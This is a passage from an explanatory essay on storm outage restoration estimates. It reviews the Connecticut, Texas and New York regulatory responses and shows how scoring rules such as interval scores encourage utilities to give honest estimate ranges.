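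United Illuminating's estimate was safe but not very informative. By the afternoon of 7 August, the day after it came out, 90% of the affected customers had power, three days before the date they had been given. The Authority still considered the estimate reasonably accurate. Eversource had substantially restored all 149 towns by midnight on 12 August. If it had given that time as the estimate for every town, it would have missed none of them, but customers would have learned much less about their own towns.

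The Authority had other good reasons to criticise Eversource. The day after the storm, the company had 160 damage assessors at work but had calculated that it needed 332. It also gave towns wrong information. The head of Newtown's local government passed on a list of areas where crews would be working overnight. His own street was on the list, but he woke up without power.

The Authority ordered cuts of 0.9 percentage points in Eversource's allowed return on equity and 0.15 points in United Illuminating's for their handling of the storm as a whole. A settlement later in 2021 replaced Eversource's cut with credits and other help for customers. Probably the most useful order on estimates was a smaller one that told United Illuminating to report after future storms whether it had met its town estimates. The company had never checked this, so the Authority did the analysis itself.

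In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl cut power to 2.7 million customers in Texas, most of them served by the Houston utility CenterPoint, whose online outage tracker had already failed. *Direct Testimony of Derek HasBrouck*, given on the company's behalf, acknowledges that estimated restoration times for individual customers were also unavailable. It still calls the restoration "highly effective", noting that CenterPoint reconnected 1.1 million customers within 36 hours of the storm leaving. Quick repairs help, but customers still without power need to know whether to plan for one more night or five.

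In *Investigation of Emergency Preparedness and Response by Utilities in Houston*, Venegoni (2024) presented the Texas commission with its staff's proposals, including that the Legislature give customers a legal right to get information about restoration times and to reach their provider by phone. The commission had begun work on a rule requiring investor-owned utilities to keep accurate outage trackers, but it had no power to require the same of city-owned utilities and cooperatives. About half of the city-owned utilities it contacted had no call centre resources.

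The staff also proposed penalties for poor service in major storms. Since 1998, Texas had excluded events that cut off at least 10% of customers from its service quality scores, so the storms in which people most needed information didn't count. These proposals were recommendations and had not been enacted. A right to information would also need an accuracy standard, because otherwise a utility could satisfy it with a guess.

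New York judges utilities partly on the accuracy of their restoration estimates. This gives utilities a reason to improve their forecasts, but the effect depends on how the regulator counts late, early and missing estimates.

### What each rule encourages

Requiring utilities to publish estimates early encourages them to guess. If the deadline for the noon outage is one o'clock, a utility can meet it with a standard three-hour estimate that has only a 10% chance of being right. Penalizing utilities only for late restoration encourages them to pad their estimates, because a utility that promises power "by next Friday" will almost never be late. Florida's 24-hour goal starts only after damage assessment, so utilities have less need to guess.

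Scoring a utility only on the estimates it publishes encourages it to withhold uncertain ones. Suppose it has 100 outages and would meet 95% of its estimates for the 60 easy ones and 50% for the 40 hard ones. It would score 77% if it published all 100 estimates and 95% if it published only the easy ones, but customers in the other 40 outages would get no estimate. Counting every missing estimate as a miss would remove this advantage but encourage guessing, because even an estimate with a 10% chance of being right would score better than a holding message.

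A regulator can avoid both problems by scoring ranges. Suppose it gives a utility one penalty point for each hour of the range's width, plus ten for each hour by which power returns outside the range. Statisticians call this an interval score. Moving one end outward by an hour adds one point but removes ten whenever power would have returned beyond that hour. The utility therefore does best by widening the range until its own forecast gives a 10% chance that power returns before the range and a 10% chance that it returns after, which makes it an 80% range.

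The next table applies this score to the noon forecast. It assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each row of the forecast, and that the last 10% falls between 2 am and noon the next day.

| Published range | Chance of being right | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pm to 7 pm | 21% | 28.5 |
| 3 pm to 10 pm | 70% | 19.5 |
| 3 pm to 2 am | 80% | 17.5 |
| Noon to noon the next day | 100% | 24 |

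The honest range has a lower expected penalty than both the narrow guess of 5 pm to 7 pm and the range that can't be wrong. If the regulator sets a 24-point penalty for an outage with no estimate, silence is worse than an honest range but better than the narrow guess. After a hurricane, the penalty for silence would have to be higher, because even honest ranges can span several days. The utility would also need time to assess the damage before the penalty applied, and could send holding messages in the meantime.

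For a text that gives a latest time and a percentage, the regulator could choose the hour and penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if power is back by then and 0 if it isn't. In the noon outage, if the chance of power being back by 10 pm is 80%, stating 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for stating 50%. The regulator has to choose the hour because a utility could pick one so late that it was almost sure to be right.
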